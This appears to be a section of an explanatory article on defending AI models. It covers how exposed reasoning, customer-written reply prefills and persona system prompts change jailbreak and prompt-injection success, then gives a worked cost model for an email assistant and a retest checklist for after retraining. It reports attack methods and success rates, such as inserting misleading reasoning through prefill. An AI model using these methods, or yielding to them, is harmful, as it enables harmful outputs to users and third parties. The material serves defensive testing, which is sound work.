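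Thinking is less safe when attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning gives an attacker more to read. The Huawei study tested four models on harmful requests and published jailbreaks, with no further attack. With thinking off, 9.3% of replies were unsafe. With thinking on, 10.8% of the final answers were unsafe, but 16.3% of replies were unsafe if the reasoning counted too.

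Some services also let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. Li and colleagues used this feature to insert misleading reasoning, which raised the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 1.5% to 75.8% against Gemini 3 Pro but left it at 0.2% against GPT-5.2. Thinking usually helped open models resist this attack because it let them reconsider. GPT-OSS-120B never failed on that set with thinking on, but failed 35.2% of the time with it off. The simplest fix is to switch the feature off for customers who don't need it.

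### A worked example with a fixed budget

Suppose a company runs an email assistant and can spend $10,000 a month protecting it. All the figures here are invented. Each month, the assistant handles a million harmless requests and faces 1,000 injection attempts. Each successful injection does $500 of damage, and each wrongly refused request loses the company $1 of business.

Longer thinking adds 2,000 tokens to each request, which takes about 20 seconds at 100 tokens per second. At $4 per million tokens, using it for all requests costs $8,000 a month. Only a quarter of requests involve reading outside email, where the injections are, so limiting the extra thinking to those requests gives the same protection for $2,000 a month. Targeted training costs $7,000 a month, including the tests.

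The total monthly cost is

$$C=B+N S d+M r c,$$

where $B$ is spending on the defence, $N$ is the number of attacks, $S$ is their success rate and $d$ is the damage per success. $M$ is the number of harmless requests, $r$ is the share wrongly refused and $c$ is the cost of each wrongful refusal.

| Defence | Spending | Attack success | Wrongly refused | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | 1.0% | $60,000 |
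| More thinking on all requests | $8,000 | 7% | 1.0% | $53,000 |
| More thinking on outside email only | $2,000 | 7% | 1.0% | $47,000 |
| Targeted training | $7,000 | 4% | 1.5% | $42,000 |
| Training, and more thinking on outside email | $9,000 | 3% | 1.5% | $39,000 |

The combination is the best option within the budget. Training plus more thinking on every request would cost $15,000, which the company can't afford.

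The ranking depends on the cost of annoying customers. If a wrongful refusal costs $3 instead of $1, the combination costs $69,000, slightly more than the $67,000 for extra thinking on outside email alone. The formula also leaves out any customers who may leave because of the 20-second delay.

Retraining can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the company updates the assistant to improve its writing, and the update removes the benefit of the targeted training but not the extra refusals. Attack success returns to 7%, and the combination now costs $59,000 a month, almost as much as having no defence. The company wouldn't notice unless it repeated its tests.

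### What to test again after each retraining

Even an ordinary system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation, can change how often an attack succeeds. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks and changed only a system prompt that gave the model a personality. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful than it was without a personality prompt. These older models don't reason at length, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones, but the test is easy to repeat.

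After each retraining, the developer should run the following tests on both the old model and the new one, with the same number of attempts:

- **Plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak.** Yong and Bach found large losses here, and a test that uses only elaborate attacks could miss the cause.
- **The fixed attacks from the last release.** These are cheap and show whether familiar protection has eroded.
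- **A fresh adaptive attacker.** It should start from scratch against each model.
- **Prompt injection in every setting where the model works.** Refusal scores can't stand in for this, and results for email may not hold for a browser or a coding tool.
- **Several thinking settings.** If outsiders can see the reasoning or the model can use tools while it reasons, the tester should score the reasoning as well as the answer.
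- **Several ordinary system prompts.** They should include the ones that customers actually use.
- **Harmless requests and ordinary tasks.** Some should look suspicious, and some should contain an injection that the model has to ignore while finishing the work.
- **External safeguards on and off.** Filters can hide a weaker model, as they did in several of Anthropic's comparisons.

If refusals have weakened, the developer can return to the pre-update model and repeat the training with some policy-based safety examples added. The developer may also have to repeat the injection training if injection resistance has weakened, and should count that work as part of the update.
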